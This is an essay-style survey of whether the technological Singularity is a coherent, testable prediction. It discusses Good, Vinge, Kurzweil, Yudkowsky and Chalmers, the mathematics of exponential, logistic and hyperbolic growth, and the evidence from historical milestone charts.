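# Is the Singularity a coherent prediction? Accelerating progress, sigmoid curves and the doubters

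## What does the Singularity predict?

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted period in which technological progress becomes so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. In most versions, this happens because intelligent machines take over the work of invention and speed it up. For decades, the word was used mainly by science-fiction writers and a small circle of futurists. By late 2026 it had entered the business press. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of views from executives, researchers and philosophers, was part of a package titled "Welcome to the Singularity". On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) reported the remark for Newsweek in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* and noted that the Singularity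 has no agreed measurable threshold or set date.

The people who gave the idea its shape were more definite than that, and several of them gave dates.

### Where the idea came from

Discussions of the Singularity usually start with a sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by Ulam (1958). Von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and a pioneer of computing, had died in February 1957. Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on. The sentence gives no date and does not mention thinking machines. The wording is Ulam's, and he does not make clear which of them brought up the word "singularity". In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a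 function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value, so the two men may have had unpredictability in mind more than a quantity growing to infinity.

In an essay published in 1955, available as Fortune's *can we survive technology* (2013), von Neumann argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had reached an absolute limit in the first half of the twentieth century. The limit was on safety rather than on progress itself, because technology had always had more territory to spread into and was now running out of room on a finite globe.

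The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines into the prediction. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and that it would probably be built within the twentieth century. It wasn't, but the missed date does not refute his argument. The more important problem is that the argument gives an order of events without a timetable. If each generation of machines takes as long to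 design as the last, or longer because the remaining improvements are harder, machines could keep improving without an explosion.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, joined the two strands. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 column in Omni magazine as his first printed piece on the Singularity. The text that people cite is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In it he called superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and remarked that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. He saw four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, links between people and machines close enough that the users count as superhuman, and improvements to human biology. The first three depend largely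 on computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main evidence. Because AI enthusiasts had a habit of promising results in thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity failed to arrive. If the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most engineers supposed, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

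The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil turned the idea into a general theory of technology. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that evolution, and technology after it, uses the products of each stage to build the next. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, and on his account a new one then takes over. He calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. His best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life.

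Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines. The Hungarian site ma.hu reported in September 2026 that he was standing by the forecast, although its article, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), gives the multiplier as a million.

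Present-day versions tend to drop the cosmic language but keep Good's loop. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sums up the view common among people who work on AI safety in three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives one measure of this transformation, a century of progress in a decade, which is a large but finite speed-up of tenfold on average.

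### Four kinds of growth

Each version depends, explicitly or implicitly, on a claim about the shape of a curve. The growth rate and the doubling time describe that shape. The growth rate is the proportion by which something grows per unit of time, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double. At a steady growth rate of 40% a year, the doubling time is just over two years.

Linear growth adds a constant amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a constant factor. A child who puts ten coins a week into a jar is saving linearly, while money at compound interest grows exponentially. Under linear growth, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, because each week's ten coins are a smaller share of what is already in the jar. Under exponential growth, the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant.

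Logistic growth is the standard example of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. It starts almost exponentially, but its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of a ceiling it has reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the curve has lost only a tenth of its original growth rate, so its early part is easy to mistake for an exponential. At half the ceiling it reaches its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper and can no longer double.

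Hyperbolic growth goes the other way. Its growth rate rises as the quantity rises, and so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose that a quantity starts at 1 and doubles after one year, then after another half a year, then after a quarter, with every doubling taking half as long as the one before. The doublings fall at these times:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

If a quantity doubles in one year and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Starting from 1, the quantity after t years is x = 2/(2 − t). It reaches 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half and 8 after a year and three quarters. It passes 1,000 about seventeen hours before the end of the second year and 1,000,000 about one minute before. At two years the formula divides by zero, so the quantity has no value. An exponential that also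 doubled in the first year would be at 4 by then and would take about twenty years to reach a million.

No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola up to the date at which it becomes infinite. Anyone who fits a hyperbola to real data is therefore also predicting that the fit will fail before that date.

A logarithmic scale makes the differences visible. Equal distances up the page stand for equal ratios, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary chart, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. The steepness of a line shows the growth rate.

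| Curve | Formula | Growth rate | Doubling time | On a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = a + bt | b/x, falling | Lengthens | Rises ever less steeply |
| Exponential | x = a·e^(rt) | r, constant | 0.693/r, constant | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic | x = c/(T − t) | 1/(T − t), rising without limit | Half the time left until T | Bends upward and becomes vertical at T |
| Logistic | x = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) | r(1 − x/K), falling to zero | Lengthens; no doubling after K/2 | Nearly straight, then bends over to horizontal |

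In the table, a, b and c are positive constants, T is the date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity, K is the ceiling of the logistic curve, and m is the time of its inflection point. The growth rate r is continuous, so growth of 40% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.34.

Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Kurzweil often speaks of "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. Like a hyperbola, this curve bends upward on a logarithmic scale, but its value is finite on every date. Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" by dividing a constant by a number that shrinks to zero, which gives a hyperbola, but he adds that growth rates stay finite in his own forecast. His Singularity is the part of the curve that would look vertical to people living through it.

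### Two meanings of "accelerating"

The claim that progress keeps accelerating has a weak sense and a strong one, and much of the dispute about the Singularity switches between them.

In the weak sense, acceleration means that the yearly gains get larger. A quantity that starts at 100 and grows by 10% a year gains 10 in the first year, 11 in the second and 12.1 in the third. Every exponential accelerates in this sense, although its growth rate is constant, and so does the lower half of every logistic curve. Gains can therefore keep increasing on a curve that will later level off. If growth slows from 50% to 40% to 35% over three years, a quantity that starts at 100 still gains 50, then 60, then 73.5.

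In the strong sense of acceleration, the growth rate itself rises, for example from 10% one year to 12% the next and 15% the year after. Only super-exponential growth does this. On a logarithmic chart, a straight line is enough for the weak sense, but the strong sense requires the line to bend upward.

Kurzweil claims both exponential and faster-than-exponential growth, and his readers do not always notice which one he means. He says that computing power per dollar has followed an upward-bending curve on a logarithmic chart, a strong claim about data that a later section returns to. But his illustrations are plain exponentials, and one of his most startling forecasts turns out to be one too. He wrote that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress, at the pace of 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same amount again in only seven. Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online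 supplement to his book, takes these as successive doublings and continues the series to show that it "quickly veers into the absurd". It does if the series is read that way, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on comes to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028.

But Kurzweil's figures are times for equal amounts of progress, which get shorter on any exponential. If the pace of progress doubles every decade, as he assumes, successive batches of twenty years' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals keep shrinking, but more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit, so nothing special happens in 2028. Bess is right that Kurzweil's prose is ambiguous, but the arithmetic behind it is less dramatic than Bess suggests.

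The same distinction appears in arguments from 2026. The technologist Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology has, but sees no sign that progress is accelerating. He accepts the weak sense and rejects the strong one, while granting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Good's explosion needs the strong sense, since each machine has to arrive sooner than the last, but a world changed beyond recognition may not need it. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, wrote in his introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike with or without an explosion. Two months later, Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubted whether discussions of AI safety should centre on the explosion. If he is right, steady exponential progress could bring about most of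 what von Neumann and Ulam talked about, and evidence against the strong sense would not refute that broader prediction.

### The two positions

Proponents argue that the trend has continued past every predicted end. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019. He wrote "Don't bet on it" of the idea that the exponential growth of computing would end too, since integrated circuits were already the fifth technology in the trend and a new technology had replaced each earlier one.

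The doubters answer that every exponential in nature ends. Bacteria run out of food, and epidemics run out of people to infect. Kurzweil's own favourite parables support their objection. In one, lily pads double every few days and spread from under 1% of a lake to all of it in the last seven doublings. The story is meant to show how suddenly an exponential can arrive, but the growth stops when the lake is covered. In the other, an emperor owes the inventor of chess one grain of rice for the first square of the board, two for the second, four for the third, and so on. Either the emperor goes bankrupt or the inventor loses his head, and in both cases the rice is never delivered in full.

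The economist Quiggin (2026) put both positions in one sentence in *The Singularity has been postponed*, a review of Kurzweil's book that he wrote in 2005 and republished in October 2026. No exponential trend can continue indefinitely, he wrote, and people have predicted the end of this one many times. Both claims are true, but neither settles much alone. A trend that is still running has necessarily outlived all earlier forecasts of its end, and an observer could have said the same the day before any past trend stopped. The doubters' rule that no exponential trend continues indefinitely is far more secure, but we can't use it to work out when this trend will end or at what level.

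The level at which progress flattens out matters as much as the date. Kurzweil accepts that there are limits, but thinks them so remote that one heading in his book reads "A Virtually Unlimited Limit". Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* assumes even less, only that exponential growth in hardware continues "at least long enough" to create humanity's successors. If growth levelled off the year after that, the curve would be a sigmoid and Vinge would still have been right.

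## Do the different versions make one coherent prediction?

Kurzweil's forecast needs growth to continue until 2045. If growth ended early, Vinge could still be right about the Singularity while Kurzweil was wrong. People who use the same word can therefore be predicting different events. The cautious versions of their claims fit together well, but the bold versions, which include the dates and the dramatic predictions, contradict one another.

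### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who believes in an intelligence explosion, divided Singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of Kurzweil's accelerating-change school is that people expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have already lived through, but should expect more, because new technology speeds up further technological progress. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

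The event-horizon school, whose main advocate is Vinge, is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. It holds that humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that once this changes, the future will be fundamentally different from the past. In the strong form of this view, nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where it would move, you would have to play chess at its level.

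The core claim of Good's intelligence-explosion school is his loop. Its strong claim is that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a chain would die out after about ten improvements, while at 1.1 it would keep growing.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. An event horizon would rule out that forecast because the forecaster would be trying to outguess a smarter mind, and an intelligence explosion would rule it out because progress would no longer run at the speed of human engineers.

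The versions conflict only about what happens after machines overtake people. A forecaster can consistently use a smooth trend to predict when that will happen, expect an intelligence explosion afterwards, and decline to describe the result, which is roughly what Vinge did. Kurzweil's position is harder to defend because he dates the Singularity sixteen years after human-level AI. To get that date, he has to extrapolate the trend through a period in which, on Good's argument, it should no longer apply.

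Yudkowsky also rejected a definition from an old FAQ of the Extropians, a futurist movement. It placed the Singularity at the inflection point, when technology develops fastest and is about to slow down. He complained that nothing follows from this definition. It would also mean that every logistic curve contains a Singularity, so the curve that doubters cite against the prediction would prove it true.

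### Does an exponential have a special point?

A coming Singularity sounds like an event at a particular place on a curve, but an exponential has no such place. Take a quantity that doubles every two years. Moving its curve ten years to the left has the same effect as multiplying every value by 32:

2^((t + 10)/2) = 32 × 2^(t/2)

A chart of any forty years therefore looks like a chart of any other forty, apart from the numbers on the vertical axis. On a linear scale, the curve stays near the bottom, reaches about 3% of its final height ten years before the end, and then rises steeply. The bend, or "knee", appears near the right-hand edge whether the chart ends in 1950 or 2050.

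Kurzweil relies on the "knee" of the exponential curve, which he defines in the first chapter of his 2005 book as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. He writes that information technology is beginning to reach it. The writer Kevin Kelly replied in 2006 with the essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that an exponential curve drawn up to the present always looks steepest at the present. If the curve is redrawn ten years later, the part that used to look steep looks flat, and a new steep part appears at the end. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later and still calls the Singularity an illusion that will always seem about to happen.

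Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded the mathematical argument but placed the special point in the curve's effects rather than on the curve itself. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three yearly doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three more doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The curve looked the same, but the consequences were far greater.

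The answer works, but it requires the forecaster to know what level of computing power transforms human life. The forecaster can use an exponential to predict when computing power will reach a given level, but has to identify the transformative level some other way.

The physicist Theodore Modis thinks the knee is meaningful and counts against Kurzweil. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) assumes that every real exponential is part of an S-curve, and places the knee at about 13% of the ceiling at the latest. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he treats the knee as roughly the point where the S-curve starts to depart from its exponential, and concludes that growth can continue only about tenfold from there, which would rule out a billionfold increase. But Kurzweil's knee is the moment when people notice the growth, and they may notice it long before the curve starts to depart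 from the exponential. For example, an epidemic can look explosive when one person in a thousand has caught the disease.

### Does the prediction need an infinity?

A hyperbola, unlike an exponential, has a specific date at which its growth rate goes to infinity. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explained in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that this is what "singularity" means in mathematics. Taken literally, a prediction of infinite growth rates would be false from the start.

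Some proponents once argued this way. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles for every two years of the designers' own time. Once machines do the designing, the next doubling takes two years, then one year, then six months, then three months, and the whole series adds up to four years. Chalmers adds that if each new machine were also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within those four years.

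After twenty doublings, the machines would be about a million times faster, and two years of their time would last about one minute of ours. In that minute, they would have to design a new processor and a factory would have to make it. The formula stops working as soon as one of these steps fails to speed up. We can't tell from its date for the infinity whether that will happen after two doublings, when the machines think four times as fast as they did at the start, or after twenty, when they think a million times as fast.

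Chalmers accepts that physics forbids the infinity, but replies that speed and intelligence might still go as far as physics allows, which is probably far beyond human capacity. He reserves "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything diverges. Kurzweil likewise told Kelly that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are large but finite. So the objection refutes only the strictest version, provided that supporters of the others stop using the finite-time formulas to predict dates.

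### Can anyone forecast the unforecastable?

The event-horizon school appears to refute itself. If nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, it seems nobody can know that it will be strange, wonderful or deadly.

One can consistently predict that prediction will fail beyond some point. Meteorologists know that detailed forecasts fail beyond a couple of weeks, even though they haven't seen the weather that follows. It is also possible to predict an outcome without knowing the details. A weak chess player can't say where Deep Blue will move, but can say with some confidence that it will win.

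Vinge retreated to about this position in 1998, during an online debate organised by the economist Robin Hanson. *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998) reduced his case to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He admitted that he liked to speculate about what would come after the Singularity, and he ranked the possibilities. A very sudden takeoff was first. The second was that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

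Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and wanted to argue about timing instead. After reading Vinge's response, he gave up. In a message that Lorrey (1998) quoted on the same mailing list, Hanson wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That was a little unfair, since Vinge had given dates in 1993. But Hanson had found a weakness in the softened claim, which is coherent but hard to test because very few observations could contradict it.

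The original charge of incoherence still holds against anyone who says the future after the Singularity is unknowable and then describes it. Kelly noticed that believers who called that future unknowable were also confident that it would make them immortal.

### Can the prediction fail?

Kurzweil expects new technologies to replace exhausted ones, so people living through a slowdown can't tell whether the trend has ended or only paused between technologies. If every slowdown counts as a pause, no observation can refute the theory, and it gives no information about when or whether the world will change. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil's law as a claim to have proved the Singularity inevitable.

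He suggested a solution in his reply to Kelly, where he wrote that a straight line on a logarithmic chart may be extended only if the technologies needed to continue it are available and will not saturate. By that rule, a trend that had slowed with no successor technology in sight would count against him. But he did not say how long a pause may last, so his critics and supporters could argue about the same slowdown for decades.

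Versions with dates are better predictions because they can be proved wrong, as Good's was. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicted a singularity by 2021, but Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later disowned both the date and the reasoning. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis calculated that an exponential trend in history's great milestones implied new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, though someone who defines milestones differently might disagree. Vinge's predicted window doesn't close until the end of 2030.

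If the Singularity doesn't happen by a predicted date, its proponents can keep the general idea and pick a later date. Doubters can likewise keep their rule that every exponential ends by saying the end will come later.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers wanted an argument that opponents would have to reject at a definite step. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

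1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a ban on research or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion true by definition. If machines lack the ability to design better machines, for example, his argument fails, because a missing ability is not a defeater.

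He gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so his argument doesn't depend on whether machines can be conscious.

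The second premise depends on whether the method people use to build the first AI can be extended to build a more intelligent one. A learning algorithm that produces a human-level system will probably produce a better one after some improvement. Other methods are harder to extend. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence every day, but nobody knows how to make it produce geniuses on demand, and a perfect simulation of a brain would be only as intelligent as that brain. Chalmers thinks an extendible method will either come first or come soon after.

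The third premise contains Good's loop, and it rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, forty-nine generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% above their starting point, so endless improvement doesn't guarantee an explosion.

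Chalmers's argument leaves speed almost entirely open, so it doesn't support 2045 or any other particular year. He reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, and for the second he needs the extra assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain. He would be right even if human-level AI arrived in 2090 and superintelligence in 2150. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, although he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

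### The objections and the 2012 reply

Chalmers raised several of the best objections himself. One is that the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity, which many researchers doubt. He answered that it needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that same ability and also improves other abilities people care about. Programming ability might explode without wisdom increasing. He also pointed out that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. It is therefore worth making only for measures that match what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

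Kelly had questioned whether humans are clever enough to start the process, since a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant and still can't build a mind smarter than its own. Chalmers calls this "failure of takeoff" and thinks it unlikely, given how well people already program. He considers diminishing returns a more serious structural obstacle. He replies that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This example shows that one increase in ability can have an enormous effect, but it is little evidence about whether the tenth or fortieth increase will.

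The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published twenty-six responses, and Chalmers answered them in 2012 in *The Singularity: A Reply*. He counted about seven wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three had engaged with his premises in detail.

One of the three, the computer scientist Drew McDermott, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements converges to a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each step to exceed a fixed minimum. This answers the logical point, but McDermott can still deny that steps of that size will keep coming. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class. According to Chalmers, they don't need to, because mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, which has plenty of room for intelligence beyond Einstein's.

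Hanson had the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that humanity might reach AI++ levels anyway, because average IQ scores have been rising and culture keeps developing. Chalmers calculated that gaining three IQ points a decade would add 90 points in three centuries. That might equal AI+, but it falls far short of AI++, which requires a gap as large as the one between a human and a mouse.

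Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, which he suspected might decide the whole argument. (The philosopher David Thorstad has since attacked it directly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*.) Chalmers's reply to his commentators does include a good test of the thesis, from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is a person whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, since a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and human brains have limits. Machine design may well be different, but Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so showing a difference requires evidence about machines.

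### Direction, speed and scale

By late 2026 the first premise looked much less speculative. Williams lists among the year's events a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic found with the company's AI model Claude. On his account, the remaining disputes are of a different kind. Three claims are common in AI safety circles: that AI will automate AI research, surpass people and transform the world. Each combines a view about the direction of AI progress with one about its speed and scale.

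Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale. They are reasons to think that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual than believers expect, but not that AI is heading in a different direction. He sympathises with these sceptics but finds none of their arguments conclusive, and he wants governments and societies to plan for the chance that the believers are right.

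His distinction explains much of the confusion among the three schools. Their core claims are mostly about direction, and one person can hold all of them at once. The schools disagree about speed and scale, which is what the dates, the smooth curves and the chain reaction describe. A prediction worth testing has to include speed, because direction alone is easy to get right. Someone who predicted in 1900 that aircraft would get faster would have been right whether aircraft reached the speed of an airliner or of a starship.

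### "The Singularity by 2045", restated

Thorstad, following earlier writers, holds that a singularity hypothesis has three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. To make the hypothesis testable, a forecaster also has to specify a growth rate, a time window and an observation that would count as failure.

Kurzweil bases his prediction on computing power. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s, and wrote in 2005 that the world was spending more than $10¹¹ a year on computation. At the predicted price, that much money would buy 10²⁵ computations per second. He estimated that matching one brain takes 10¹⁶, so each year's new hardware would match a billion brains.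 Anyone can check such figures as the years pass. AI Impacts describes the rest of his case as a guess about how much computation would disrupt society, and the hardware could arrive on time without disrupting anything.

Inflation-adjusted world output is closer to what the prediction is about. It misses much of the value of free or entirely new goods, but statisticians already publish it, and its growth rate doesn't depend on how we choose to scale intelligence.

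MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard, a century of progress in a decade, can be applied to the growth rate of output. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which would multiply it by 19 over a century. Fitting that growth into ten years would take 34% a year, a doubling every two years and four months. Other authors mean much faster growth. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a new era in which the world economy doubles about every two weeks, which would multiply it by 67 million in a year. An economy growing at 34% a year would fulfil the first prediction but fall far short of the second, so a forecaster has to say which one they mean.

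The window should be long enough to exclude a freak year. Five years at 34% multiply output by 4.4, which is half a century of ordinary growth. The claim then reads:

*In some period of five consecutive calendar years ending no later than 31 December 2045, inflation-adjusted world output will grow at least 4.4-fold from its previous peak.*

The words "from its previous peak" keep a recovery after a war or depression from counting as a Singularity. If the figures up to 2045 contain no such period, the claim is false, even if someone calls the slow years a pause between technologies. The evidence would start to come in before 2045. The last possible period begins in January 2041, and if output grew by only 3% in each of that period's first two years, it would then have to grow by 60% a year for three years.

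This tests whether the world has been transformed, whatever the cause, so an intelligence explosion needs a separate claim. One suitable quantity for that claim could be an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Williams, the time horizon for certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and closer to every three or four months since 2024.

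| | Transformed world | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Inflation-adjusted world output | Time horizon on a set of tasks fixed in advance |
| Growth rate | 4.4-fold in five years | Four doublings in a row, each taking at most three-quarters as long as the last |
| Time window | Five calendar years ending by 31 December 2045 | After AI systems take over most AI research, and by 31 December 2045 |
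| Refuting observation | No such five years in the figures up to 2045 | No such run of doublings by that date |

If the first of the four doublings took four months, all four would take eleven months. The faster doubling since 2024 doesn't yet satisfy the claim, which requires the doubling time to shorten three times in a row and machines to do most of the research. Judges would also have to agree beforehand on what "most AI research" means, which may be the hardest term to define.

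Either claim could be true without the other. AI might improve explosively while regulation, construction and human habits hold the economy back, or it might improve steadily and still transform the economy. If output grew by 3% a year until 2045 and took off in 2060, the forecast for 2045 would be false, but Chalmers, who allowed centuries, could still be right.

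## Do population, output and the milestones of history show acceleration?

Both restated claims concern the years up to 2045, but Kurzweil bases his confidence about those years largely on the past. He thinks all evolution accelerates, so the Singularity would only continue a pattern billions of years old. Researchers have looked for this pattern in lists of great events, world population and world economic output. The lists have attracted the most attention, although they are much weaker evidence than the population figures.

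### The law of accelerating returns as history

Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each stage of evolution speeds up the next. In a 2006 article, Kurzweil wrote that the Cambrian explosion, which produced the body plans of animals, took about ten million years, a hundredth as long as the stage before it. By his account, *Homo sapiens* evolved in a few hundred thousand years. The first technologies, such as stone tools, fire and the wheel, took tens of thousands of years, and the printing press took a century to spread.

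The durations alone don't establish a law of acceleration, which has to specify a rate. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that the rate of "paradigm shifts", his term for fundamental changes of method, is doubling about every decade. Ten doublings multiply a rate by 1,024, which is why he expects the twenty-first century to bring almost a thousand times as much technological change as the twentieth. If the same rule is applied to the past, there were twenty doublings between 1800 and 2000, so a whole year of progress in 1800 would have taken about thirty seconds in 2000. That is hard to believe of a period that had the steam engine and the first vaccine.

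Kurzweil avoids this result by saying that the acceleration has itself sped up, so doublings used to take longer. But a doubling time that can vary is difficult to test. He also gives no unit for measuring change, so readers can't check his claim that more change happened in the nineteenth century than in the previous nine centuries, and more still in the first twenty years of the twentieth.

### The countdown chart

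Kurzweil attempted to measure acceleration with his "Countdown to Singularity" chart. For milestones from the origin of life to the computer, it plots the time until the next milestone against the milestone's age, on logarithmic axes. The points fall roughly along a straight line, from gaps of billions of years among the oldest events to gaps of decades among the newest.

If the line slopes at 45 degrees, each gap is a constant fraction of the event's age. If that fraction is a half, a milestone 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and infinitely many fit in before the present. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity at age zero, which is the date the chart is drawn.

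In *The Singularity* (2005), a Washington Monthly blogger took the chart in Kurzweil's book, which stopped about thirty years before publication, and extended its line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a plot with two logarithmic axes can't validly be extended, because a logarithmic time axis cannot run into the future. He said the chart shows only that progress accelerated in the past. For forecasting he preferred an ordinary time axis, on which he had plotted how long new communication technologies took to reach mass use.

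He is right about the axis, but his answer means the countdown chart can't be a countdown to anything. The chart also doesn't match his law, under which the gap between events halves every decade and so shrinks exponentially. On the chart, the gap halves whenever the event's age halves, so it shrinks hyperbolically.

### Do people just remember recent events better?

The most damaging objection is that the line may come from how people choose which events to list. Suppose important events have always happened at a constant pace, and a historian picks three from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, three from 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, and so on. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is about 2.15 times as old as the next, and the gap between them is about 54% of the older event's age. The events then form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, although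 nothing has accelerated.

The layout of the chart also contributes to the pattern. The time from one event to the next can't exceed the first event's age, because both events are in the past, so no point can lie above the diagonal. Points could lie far below it if the lists included ancient events a few centuries apart, but nobody can date events from two billion years ago that precisely.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this objection to his own list of milestones. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he arranged them so that the intervals between them shrank towards a date around 2040, then asked whether the pattern might be a by-product of memory. People and societies may give equal amounts of memory to successive periods of the past, even though each period is much shorter than the one before. He suggested that this could also explain why there have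 always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near.

Kurzweil replies that he didn't choose the points. His book uses fifteen lists, although his 2006 article says fourteen. They include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and most of the compilers were not discussing acceleration. The compilers disagree about matters such as when language and agriculture began, which spreads the points out, but the points still follow the line.

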